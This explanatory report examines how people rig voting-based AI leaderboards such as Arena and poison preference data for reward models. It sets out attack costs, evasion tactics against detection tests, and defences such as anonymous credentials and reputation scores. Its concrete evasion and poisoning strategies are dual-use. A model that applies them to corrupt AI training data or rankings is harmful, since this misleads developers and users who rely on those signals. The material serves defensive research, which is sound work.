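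Limits on update size were much less effective when the backdoor targeted rare inputs, such as a 7 written in the European style or aeroplanes in one airline's colours. Few honest clients have such images, so their updates do little to counteract the backdoor, and the attacker can succeed with an update small enough to stay within the limit. A secret word in a prompt, like the one Rando and Tramèr used, is an extreme case, because honest contributors would almost never have a comparison that contained it.

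## Evidence from public voting sites and paid annotation

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. In simulated attacks based on its public voting records, a few hundred to a few thousand dishonest votes were often enough to move a model several places in the ranking. The site can catch careless attackers if it knows which votes came from the same person. But the average voter in those records cast fewer than four votes, so an attacker with many accounts could cast just as few from each. Paid annotators leave much longer records, but outsiders often can't see them.

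### How many votes it takes to change the ranking

Arena is open to everyone. A visitor enters a prompt, gets answers from two models, and votes before the site reveals the models' names. The site uses all the votes to calculate a Bradley-Terry score for each model. The data may also influence how models behave. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models on the site, to help them improve those models.

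*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker using a record of 1.67 million votes from about 477,000 users. The attacker votes for one chosen model whenever it appears and skips all other comparisons. If the attacker could always recognize the chosen model, 1,246 votes would lift the lowest-ranked model from 129th place to 79th. The attacker would have to view about 80,000 comparisons to cast those votes, because each model appears in fewer than 2% of comparisons.

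The next table assumes that the attacker recognises the chosen model 95% of the time.

| Model | Change in rank | Dishonest votes | Comparisons viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4th to 5th | 163 | 10,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

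The 1,246 dishonest votes were less than 0.1% of the whole record but about a third of LLaMA-13B's votes after the attack, because the model had only 2,443 before it. The percentage of the whole record is therefore not comparable with the shares of poisoned data in the laboratory experiments on reward models.

An attacker can also raise a target model's ranking through comparisons in which it doesn't appear. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, did this by exploiting the way all the scores depend on one another. If a model that the target has often beaten gains points, the target's past wins count for more and its own score rises. With 20,000 new comparisons, attackers who manipulated only those involving the target raised it by about four places on average, and attackers who manipulated every comparison raised it by about ten.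 Even when the target never appeared in the new comparisons, it rose by five or six places. The 20,000 figure is the number of comparisons viewed, not the number of dishonest votes.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on a smaller public set of about 100,000 Arena votes. Fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes could move many models up two or three places, and 10,000 could move a model up by as many as 20. In one attack, every vote was honest and the attacker only chose prompts that suited the target model. Using Hungarian prompts, for example, moved one model from 33rd place to 18th.

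The number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so by a rough extrapolation, raising a model two or three places there could take up to 100,000 manipulated votes. The site's rankings for code and search are closer in size to the dataset Fleisig and colleagues tested. All three teams ran their attacks on stored votes rather than casting dishonest votes on the live site.

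### Looking for dishonest voters

Huang and colleagues propose a statistical test for unusual voters:

1. Use past votes to estimate how likely an honest user is to make each choice.
2. Multiply these probabilities over all of one user's votes. The result, L, is the probability that an honest user would have voted in the same way.
3. Calculate T = −2 ln L, which is larger for more unusual votes.
4. Simulate many honest users and flag the real user if fewer than 1% of the simulated ones have a T at least as large.

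The test requires a record of which votes came from the same user, and enough votes from that user. Suppose a user picks the weaker model in three comparisons where honest voters choose the stronger one 75% of the time. An honest user would do the same with probability 0.25³, or 1.6%, which is too high for the test to flag the user. A fourth such vote lowers the probability to 0.4%, and the test flags the user. In the records that Huang and colleagues used, the average user had cast 3.5 votes.

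In simulations, the test caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target didn't appear. It missed attackers who followed the public ranking then, because they behaved much like honest voters. Min and colleagues found that attackers could also evade the test by casting some normal votes. When about 20% of one attack's votes were normal, the test detected the attack only 20% of the time, and the target still gained more than 85% as many places as before.

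Huang and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to the published ranking to help catch attackers. An attacker who copies the ranking makes different choices from honest voters, and the site can look for those differences. More noise makes this detection easier but misleads everyone who relies on the ranking. Unlike privacy noise on labels, this noise helps expose attackers, because the site keeps its own records exact.

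A simpler check flags people who repeatedly abstain or declare a tie. When a user gave 100 such responses in a row, Min and colleagues ignored that user's next 200 votes, which removed 80% of the gain from one attack. An attacker can evade this check by voting at random in comparisons where they would otherwise abstain or declare a tie.

Attackers can also spread their activity over many accounts. About 360 accounts could cast the 1,246 votes at the average rate of 3.5 each. Each account would have to view more than 220 comparisons, which a site could notice if it linked visits as well as votes. Fleisig and colleagues recommend preventing users from viewing many comparisons without voting. An attacker who manipulates every comparison wouldn't need to view any without voting, but would need about 5,700 accounts to cast 20,000 votes at the same rate.

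### Making attacks more expensive

Huang and colleagues express the cost of an attack as

⌈N/m⌉ · (cost per account) + N · (cost per action) + preparation.

Here N is the number of actions (votes or comparisons viewed), m is the number the site allows per account, and ⌈N/m⌉ is N/m rounded up. Without defences, an attacker needs only one account, and the main expense is preparation, which Huang and colleagues put at no more than $440. If the site allowed 100 comparisons per account, viewing 80,000 would take 800 accounts.

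Requiring a login linked to an email address, phone number or social media profile makes each account more expensive for an attacker. Honest people usually have one of these already, but Huang and colleagues warn that they may use the site differently once they no longer feel anonymous. A site without accounts can limit votes per internet address, but an attacker can use more addresses, and honest people who share an address might have to share its limit.

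Rejecting reused prompts requires no information about the voter. Huang and colleagues estimate that it would add about $2.20 per action to an attacker's costs, or $176,000 for 80,000 comparisons. This estimate may be too high, because Min and colleagues' attacks still worked on new prompts without further preparation.

### Defences that work on anonymous votes

Some defences examine only the votes. Min and colleagues tested one that discards a vote if the losing model had been a strong favourite. When it discarded only votes against models with at least a 90% chance of winning, the two strongest attacks still raised the target model by nine or ten places, about as much as with no filter. Lowering the threshold to 70% reduced the gain to six or seven places.

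The filter also removes honest votes. If one model beats another in 75% of honest comparisons, a 70% threshold discards the other 25%, so the favourite appears to win every time. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), removing even a few votes can change which models rank highest on Arena and similar sites.

The filter would also miss the attack in which people vote honestly on carefully chosen prompts. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts, for instance by language, and giving each group equal weight. An attacker could respond by choosing prompts from a less obvious group. In the Fleisig team's tests, selecting prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics moved models by up to 14 places in the ranking.

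Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, calculate how many forged votes a ranking can withstand, without trying to find them. In their method, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on model A in every comparison with model B. The number λ sets the size of the bet. A win for A multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ/2, a win for B multiplies it by 1 − λ/2, and a tie leaves it unchanged.

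If A is no better than B and all votes are genuine, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Each forged vote can multiply the money by at most 1 + λ/2. If the gambler has K units, the claim that A is better can therefore withstand

ln(K/20) / ln(1 + λ/2)

forged votes, rounded down. Suppose A wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons and λ is 0.2. The gambler then has about 3.4 million units, and the claim withstands 126 forged votes. For comparison, 200 forged votes would produce the same 600 wins if the other 800 votes split evenly. Attackers who can see genuine votes and then reverse them are more dangerous, and the claim withstands only 60 such changes.

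On real Arena votes, claims about clearly separated models held up against about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, while the claim about the closest of the four pairs shown held up against about 200. In simulated attacks with 400 rigged votes, ordinary confidence intervals always supported the wrong order, while the matching version of Khosravi and Huo's method did so about 1% of the time.

The method works with fully anonymous votes, but it doesn't identify forged ones, and the site still has to estimate how many there might be. It also needs many votes on the same two models, whereas training data often contains only one label for each pair of answers, so the method can't protect those labels individually.

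| Defence | What the site needs to know | How an attacker can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Login | An account linked to an email address, phone number or profile | Obtain more accounts |
| Voting limits | The account or internet address | Use more accounts or addresses |
| Check for repeated abstentions or ties | Which responses came from the same person | Vote at random on other models |
| Test for unusual voters | Which votes came from the same person | Follow the public ranking on other models |
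| CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) | Nothing about the voter | Pay a service to solve it |
| Rejecting reused prompts | The prompts | Write new prompts |
| Filtering unlikely votes | The votes and past results | Cast more plausible votes |
| Equal weight for groups of prompts | The prompts | Choose a less obvious group |
| Stating how many forged votes a claim withstands | The votes | Forge more than the stated number |

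### What Arena has changed

Huang and colleagues told Arena about their attack in August 2024 and then worked with its developers on defences. The site already had bot protection, voting limits and a way to detect malicious users. In 2025 Huang's team reported that it was adding a CAPTCHA and a login. An older page, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, named Sybil attacks as a concern and announced plans for statistical defences and optional logins. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026) doesn't mention safeguards against vote fraud. The site may still have safeguards that its developers prefer not to describe to attackers.

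Arena has also changed what it promises to publish. In the older policy, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind its public ranking from July 2025. In the newer policy, the company promises to release "a fraction of the data collected from the platform", though it says that anyone can still audit the ranking.

Publishing every vote helps both independent researchers and attackers. In Min and colleagues' most realistic simulation, attackers with access to past votes raised models by about five places in the ranking on average, compared with about three for attackers who saw only the published scores. Full publication would also defeat the trap described earlier, because anyone could calculate the accurate ranking.

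According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons in March 2026 and has counted the resulting votes since May. Voters in these comparisons tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena corrected both biases by adding terms to its Bradley-Terry calculation.

This correction doesn't require any information about individual voters, because the site's operators know where each answer appeared and which company made each model. A campaign of dishonest votes for one model would be much harder to correct this way, since it would look the same as real popularity.

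In June 2026, Arena introduced a ranking of AI agents that also uses signals such as file downloads and repeated attempts. Faking these signals might take an attacker more work than casting a vote, but the signals also come from users.

### What outsiders can see of paid annotation

The public vote file that Khosravi and Huo used contains a hashed identifier for each voter. The identifier is a lasting pseudonym, so independent researchers can use it to look for unusual voters, but like any such pseudonym, it reduces voters' privacy.

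Datasets from paid annotators are less consistent about including annotator identifiers, which, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, "may be available, but not reliably". Without identifiers, outsiders can't analyse the labels by annotator.

PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of ratings by individual annotators, allow this kind of analysis. Ghafouri and colleagues chose them because they include similar prompts rated by the same person. They note that more widely used datasets lack the repeated questions or timing information needed for such a study. A developer may keep these details private, and then only the developer can look for suspicious annotators.

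### Telling fraud from poisoning

Some annotators may cheat to earn money with less effort, without wanting to change the model. They might click at random, share an account or let a language model answer for them. These kinds of fraud look different from each other, and some look like poisoning.

Random clicking is the easiest to detect. Someone who clicks at random agrees with other annotators 50% of the time, compared with about 73% for InstructGPT's contractors. By a rough calculation, this gap is twice the sampling error after fewer than 20 shared comparisons. Reaching the same threshold takes around 1,600 for the earlier example of an annotator who secretly reverses 5% of their labels.

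Several honest people may share an account, which could make its answers look inconsistent or keep it active for implausibly long hours. Checking working hours requires account and timing data but not the labels.

Automated answers are harder to tell from poisoning. Annotators who use the same language model will make many of the same mistakes, so a method for detecting colluders could flag them. They may also pass checks that use questions with known answers, because a good language model can answer those correctly. The reward model would then learn the language model's preferences, even though nobody intended to poison it.

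Unusual records alone don't show whether an annotator was cheating or trying to poison the training data. A developer can remove the labels in either case. Better pay or clearer rules might then reduce ordinary cheating, but a poisoner is more likely to return with a new account and a less obvious strategy.

### When filters remove honest people

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent annotators by comparing each person's scores for very similar prompts. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if it differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

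In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators was also more lenient, rating prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators therefore raised the harm ratings, and it changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. Whether a reward model trained on the filtered data would be better remains an open question.

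Demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so this filter probably wouldn't remove many more people from one social group than from another. But it does little against a careful poisoner, who can give the same false answer every time.

Filtering people by how often they agree with others is riskier for honest minorities. Suppose a developer gives everyone 100 test comparisons and removes those who match the majority view less than 75% of the time. The table shows roughly how many people this rule would remove from three hypothetical groups.

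| Annotators | Expected match with the majority view | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary annotators | 84% | About 1% |
| Poisoners who reverse 5% of their labels | 81% | About 7% |
| Honest people with minority views | 70% | About 84% |

If the minority made up 10% of honest annotators before the filter, it would make up less than 2% afterwards. Most of the poisoners would remain. A stricter threshold would catch more of them, but it would remove almost everyone in the minority first.

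A developer could reduce this risk by checking whether suspected annotators have the same unusual views on questions that no attacker would care about. People with different values should differ from the majority on many related questions, while a poisoner has a reason to lie only where it helps the attack. This check also requires linking each annotator's labels, which strong anonymity would prevent. Privacy protections can therefore make it harder to clear honest annotators as well as to find dishonest ones.

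### What the lack of reported attacks means

In Huang and colleagues' paper, the Arena team stated that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. At least one anonymous forum user has claimed to have manipulated it to win bets, but outsiders can't easily check such a claim. They therefore can't tell from public information how often people try to rig the ranking or succeed.

A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none occurred when the available tests miss most careful attackers. If three attackers each used the strategy that Min and colleagues' test detected only 20% of the time, the test would miss all three with probability 0.8³, or 51%. Paid annotation has the same problem, because nobody has identified a successful poisoner's labels as false.

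A voting site or annotation company could test its defences by hiring people to cast dishonest votes, counting how many were caught and leaving all the staged votes out of the published ranking or training data. This would measure how often the defences miss known kinds of attack, but not how many real attackers there are. Fleisig and colleagues avoided tests on live rankings for ethical reasons, but they call for such tests.

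## Designs for anonymous contributors who can still be limited and rated

A defender wants to limit each person to one account, compare each person's answers, and exclude anyone who poisons the data, none of which requires knowing people's names. Researchers have designed anonymous credentials that enforce the one-account limit, and have built crowdsourcing prototypes that keep a hidden score for each anonymous worker. These designs can stop one person from using many accounts, but they protect much less against hired people with genuine credentials, or against a contributor who earns a good score before starting to lie.

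### Issuing, presenting and checking a credential

With an anonymous credential, one organisation checks who people are and another receives their labels. Lu, Tang and Wang (2018), in *ZebraLancer*, describe a crowdsourcing system that uses a simple version:

1. Issue: the contributor creates a secret key and a matching public key. A registration authority checks the person's identity, makes sure they haven't registered before and signs the public key.
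2. Present: to submit an answer, the contributor calculates a tag t = H(p, sk). Here sk is the secret key, p is the name of the task, and H is a hash function, which turns any input into a number that nobody can feasibly turn back. The contributor sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that it comes from a key the authority has signed.
3. Detect reuse: the same key and the same p always give the same tag, so the system can reject a second answer to the same task. For a different task, the same person's tag looks unrelated.

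Even the authority can't tell whose tag it is looking at, because it never learns the secret keys.

In a preference-labelling project, the choice of p would determine how much the developer could link.

| What p names | Labels the developer can link to one person | How long a ban on the tag lasts |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | None, except repeated votes on that comparison | Only for that comparison |
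| A batch of 100 comparisons | 100 | Until the batch ends |
| A month | All labels from that month | Until the month ends |
| The whole project | All labels | As long as the project |

A ban can outlast the tag if contributors also prove that none of the banned tags came from their key. This keeps out a banned person without linking any more labels, but the proof takes more work with every ban. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, traces the idea of blocking anonymous users to Nymble, a 2007 system that let sites blacklist users without learning their internet addresses.

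### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes credentials that prove only that the holder is a real person. An issuer gives each person at most one. The holder appears on each site under a different pseudonym, and nobody can connect these pseudonyms, even if the sites and the issuer work together. A government could, for example, offer a credential to everyone with a tax number.

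A site could use the pseudonym for all three of the defender's purposes by allowing one account per credential, comparing the labels from that account and refusing the holder after a ban. But the limit applies to each issuer separately, so a person with credentials from three issuers could open three accounts on a site that accepts all three.

### Tokens that leave no pseudonym

Porcelli's own proposal hides more from the site. It relies on the digital identity wallets that EU countries are due to provide by December 2026:

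1. Once per period, a person's wallet shows an identity credential to an issuer.
2. The person's browser creates k random tokens and disguises them. The issuer signs them without seeing what they are.
3. The browser removes the disguise and stores the signed tokens.
4. When the person visits a site, the browser hands over one token. The site checks the signature, makes sure that nobody has used the token there before and opens a session.

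A small example shows how an issuer can sign a token without seeing it. Suppose the issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. Every result below is the remainder after division by 33.

- The browser picks the token 5 and the disguise 2, calculates 5 × 2³ = 7 and sends 7 to the issuer.
- The issuer signs it by calculating 7⁷ = 28.
- The browser divides 28 by 2 and gets the signature 14.
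- The site checks that 14³ = 5, so the signature fits the token.

The issuer has seen 7 and 28, and the site has seen 5 and 14. The issuer can't connect the two pairs, because other tokens with other disguises would also have produced 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the secret number.

If a site accepts tokens from several issuers, and issuer i gives each person kᵢ tokens per period, one person can open at most k₁ + k₂ + … sessions there per period. This limits how often a person can appear but gives the site no lasting pseudonym, so a defender can link labels within a session but not between sessions. A session of 20 comparisons would be enough to catch someone who clicks at random, but catching the contributor in the earlier example who reverses 5% of their labels takes about 1,600.

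The site also can't keep anyone out, because a person whose session it ends can return with the next token, and Porcelli expects issuers to set k well above what ordinary browsing requires. The issuer could refuse to sign more tokens, but it doesn't see how people use them, and the site can't report whose token was abused. The site may still be able to link some sessions by internet address, unless visitors hide theirs. Porcelli concludes that comments and votes need a separate pseudonym for each site, which the wallets don't yet support in a form that limits each person to one pseudonym per site.

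The proposal also excludes anyone without an EU identity credential and a device to hold it. Preference data collected this way would leave out the views of most of the world's population and many professional annotators.

### ZebraLancer: answers linked within one task

ZebraLancer uses its tags to pay anonymous workers fairly. The person requesting answers deposits the payment in a program on a blockchain, a public record that no single party controls. Workers submit encrypted answers that only the requester can read. The requester then proves that each payment follows the published rule, such as an equal share for everyone who agreed with the majority. If no valid proof arrives in time, the program divides the money equally among the workers.

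Contributors have to trust the registration authority to register each person only once, but they don't have to trust it to protect their anonymity. The public can see whether two submissions to the same task came from the same person, but can't see the answers or link one person's submissions across tasks.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on image labelling with 3 to 11 answers per task. An ordinary computer took 62 to 78 seconds to prepare one anonymous submission. For 11 answers, the requester's proof took almost two hours and 56 GB of memory. Proofs have since become much faster. Porcelli cites a recent method that lets a phone prove in under a second that its user holds an identity credential.

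The system has no lasting scores, so a worker with a terrible record looks the same as a new one. Lu and colleagues also do not address collusion between many identities, noting that it is unclear how to handle this even when a trusted company runs the platform.

### AVeCQ: a score that nobody else can see

Damle, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *AVeCQ*, add a score that follows workers from task to task without linking the tasks. It is the share of a worker's past answers that were right, starting from one right and one wrong:

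score = (right + 1) / (right + wrong + 2).

The worker's score is hidden in a commitment, like the hidden votes under secure aggregation, and the system works as follows:

1. The registration authority adds a commitment to the worker's starting score to a public list.
2. To join a task, the worker proves that one of the entries on the list is theirs and that its score is high enough, without revealing the entry or the score. The worker also sends a hash of the entry and a secret identifier.
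3. The requester compares the worker's answer with the final answer and adds the result to the hidden score without opening it. The updated score goes on the list as a new entry, with a proof that the requester followed the published rule.
4. The worker must use the new entry next time. Using the old one again would produce the same hash and expose the attempt.

The last step stops workers from discarding a bad result and returning to an earlier score. It also makes them wait for each update before starting another task.

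The requester sees the answers but learns only that each worker's score meets the minimum. As in ZebraLancer, the authority has to register each person only once and cannot track workers between tasks. With 39 workers choosing between two labels for an image, the whole process took less than eight minutes. Damle and colleagues also tested it with 128 workers who rated a product on a five-point scale.

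They consider privacy noise impractical for such a system because it distorts the comparison between a contributor's answer and the final answer. With randomised response at ε = 1, for example, a contributor who is right 90% of the time would appear to be right only 68% of the time, so a minimum score of 75% would exclude almost everyone. Cryptography can hide the score without distorting it.

### Proving that labels were combined correctly

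A developer who can exclude anonymous contributors could exclude them unfairly. *Evaluate and Guard the Wisdom of Crowds* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents zkTI, a method for proving that an organisation combined labels and rated workers by an agreed rule. Workers first publish commitments to their answers. The organisation then estimates the right answers and each worker's reliability, and proves that it derived both from the committed answers.

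One of the rules gives more weight to reliable workers, much as the Dawid-Skene model does, so one worker who is right 90% of the time can outvote two who are right 60% of the time.

The organisation that combines the labels sees every answer, so workers have to trust it with their privacy. They don't have to trust its calculation, because other people can check the proof without seeing the answers. In the basic version, those people can see the reliability scores, though cryptographic commitments could hide these too.

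For 30 workers and 100 tasks, producing the proof took 24 to 68 seconds, depending on the rule and the proof system. On the largest real dataset, which had 4,212 answers from 39 workers, weighting workers by reliability gave the right answer 78.4% of the time, compared with 75.9% for a simple majority vote.

For preference data, such a proof could show that a developer removed only the contributors its published rule excludes. This would be useful because a filter can change many of the majority verdicts, as Ghafouri and colleagues found. The proof wouldn't show that the rule itself was fair.

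| System | Who has to be trusted | What others learn | Measured cost | Size of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLancer | The authority, to register each person once | The requester sees the answers; the public can link submissions within a task | 62–78 s per submission; almost 2 hours for the requester's proof | 11 answers |
| AVeCQ | The authority, to register each person once | The requester sees the answers and whether each score is high enough | Under 8 minutes for 39 workers | 128 workers |
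| zkTI | The organisation that combines the labels, to protect privacy | That organisation sees all answers; others see reliability scores | 24–68 s to prove the result for 3,000 answers | 4,212 answers |

### A round of preference labelling

None of these systems was built for preference data, but a developer could combine their parts. In the following hypothetical round, each batch contains 100 comparisons, including ten hidden test questions that the developer's staff have already answered.

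1. Enrolment: an issuer checks the contributor's identity document, signs their public key and records a hidden starting score of 50%.
2. Admission: the contributor proves that their latest score is at least 75% or that nobody has rated them yet.
3. Labelling: the contributor labels the batch under a single tag. The developer can therefore compare the 100 labels with each other and with those of other people who receive the same batch.
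4. Hidden test questions: the developer has already published commitments to the test questions and their answers, so it can't choose them afterwards to suit its purposes.
5. Score update: suppose the contributor gets nine of the ten test questions right. The score rises to 10 out of 12, or 83%, and the developer proves that the update is correct. The contributor learns how many answers were right but not which questions were tests.
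6. Exclusion: someone who gets only five right has 6 out of 12, or 50%, and can't join another batch. The issuer won't register the same person again.

One proof per batch is affordable even at ZebraLancer's speed. A separate proof for every label would take about two hours per batch.

The batch tag also preserves some of the evidence that exposes colluders. Two people who gave the same false answer on 10% of comparisons would stand out after about 60 shared labels, so one batch could be enough. If they lied on only 1%, the developer would need about 4,000 shared labels, which would be spread over 40 batches that it couldn't link to each other.

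Punishing suspected colluders is harder than detecting them. The developer has to prove that every score update follows a public rule, so the limit on how much two contributors can agree before they are suspected would have to be public too. Colluders could then stay just below it. The alternative is to let the developer lower scores at its discretion, but it could then also exclude honest people whose views it disliked.

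### One person with many accounts

Credentials are most effective against an attacker who needs many accounts. In the Arena example, an attacker needed about 360 ordinary-looking accounts to cast 1,246 votes. If each person could get only one credential, the attacker would need the credentials of about 360 people. If the site accepted credentials from five issuers and each person could get one from every issuer, about 72 people would be enough.

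The cryptography alone doesn't enforce the limit. *Differential Trust* (2026), which proposes anonymous credentials for uses such as voting, points out that stopping Sybil attacks in practice requires an external limit on how many credentials each person or organisation can obtain. If an issuer is careless or corrupt, one person can get many valid credentials, and every site that trusts the issuer will accept them.

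The current design of the EU wallets lets a user create several pseudonyms with the same issuer, and a person may have more than one wallet. For now, the token limit in the Clear Human Web therefore applies to each pseudonym, not to each person.

### Many hired people with genuine credentials

An attacker who can't create accounts can pay people who already have them. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, analyse what it costs to keep the influence of s participants over T periods. If the attacker can buy something once, reuse it and move it between accounts, the cost is at most

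s · r + h,

where r is the price of one participant's share and h is the cost of coordination. Apart from h, it doesn't grow with time. If every account requires new effort in every period, and nobody can transfer that effort, the cost is at least

s · T · r.

Suppose an attacker needs 360 accounts for 12 months, and the price is $25 per account. Buying them once would cost $9,000, while paying for them every month would cost $108,000. The $25 price is illustrative, but it equals the median in a marketplace study that Porcelli cites, which found AI agents hiring people for tasks that included credential fraud.

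Human labelling belongs to the more expensive category in theory, because each person has limited time. Maleki and colleagues warn that this holds only if people can't resell or share their credentials, pass the work to others or automate it. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure how often these things happen.

Idena, an earlier network that verified people through tests everyone took at the same time, attracted organisers who paid participants for access to their accounts. Porcelli cites research showing that 23 entities controlled about 40% or more of the accounts by May 2022.

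A genuine credential also doesn't show that its holder did the judging. The Clear Human Web deliberately allows people to use software that acts for them. One attacker could therefore rent 360 credentials and have a language model label everything. The model could vary its answers so the accounts didn't look too similar.

A developer could raise an attacker's costs by making contributors prove in every batch that they are present in person. This would turn a one-off purchase into a recurring expense, but it would also inconvenience honest contributors, and hired people could still pass the check.

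Porcelli mentions two other deterrents. One kind of token reveals its owner after too many uses in the same place. Another lets a buyer steal the seller's secret, which makes selling access risky. Neither has been built, and neither would deter someone who uses their own credential to label as the attacker instructs.

### A patient contributor

A score based on past answers is vulnerable to someone who behaves well at first. Suppose a contributor labels 20 batches honestly and gets 180 of the 200 test questions right, for a score of 90%. The contributor then reverses every label and gets one in ten test questions right. The score stays above 75% for four batches and falls to 74% after the fifth, by which time the developer has accepted 500 reversed labels.

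The developer could limit the damage by counting only the latest 50 test questions. The score would then fall to 73% after one batch, or 100 reversed labels. But scores based on fewer questions are less reliable. An honest contributor who matches the staff's answers 80% of the time would have about a 19% chance of being below the minimum at any given check, compared with about 5% if the score covered 200 questions.

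A more careful attacker would never lose access. Someone who normally gets 90% of test questions right could reverse about 18% of their labels and keep an average score of just over 75%. The four annotators in the earlier example had to lie on only about 9% of their labels to poison 0.5% of a dataset, so their scores would be about 83%. They might still expose each other if several of them labelled the same batch. If they lied only on topics that the test questions didn't cover, their scores wouldn't fall at all.

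Giving reliable contributors more weight increases the benefit to an attacker of building a good rating before submitting poisoned feedback. Under the rule Liu and colleagues use, an attacker rated 90% reliable would outvote five honest people rated 60% reliable.

Hidden scores also make mistakes harder to correct. A contributor whose honest views differ from the staff's may fall below the minimum score just as a poisoner does, and the developer can't check that person's earlier batches for the consistent differences that would suggest sincere beliefs. The developer could let contributors reveal their tags in an appeal, but they would lose some anonymity by doing so.

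### How a history can identify its author

A developer could avoid many of these difficulties by giving each contributor one pseudonym for the whole project. Damle and colleagues reject this because requesters may be able to identify people from a long series of answers alone. Lu and colleagues give the example of someone whose frequent traffic reports together show where they travel.

A contributor's set of preference labels quickly becomes distinctive. If two people agree on 73% of comparisons and each comparison is independent, the chance that they agree on 30 in a row is less than 1 in 10,000. In a group of 10,000 contributors, a list of 30 choices would therefore match fewer than one other person's list on average. Someone who already knows a contributor's opinions could recognise a unique list even without a name attached. Prompts that contributors write themselves can reveal much more.

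Using a new tag for each batch reduces this risk, but a developer could partly undo the protection by repeating comparisons across batches. If the answers under two tags were nearly identical, the tags probably belonged to the same person. People don't always repeat their own choices, so the developer would need more than 30 repeated comparisons, but these would fit in a batch of 100.
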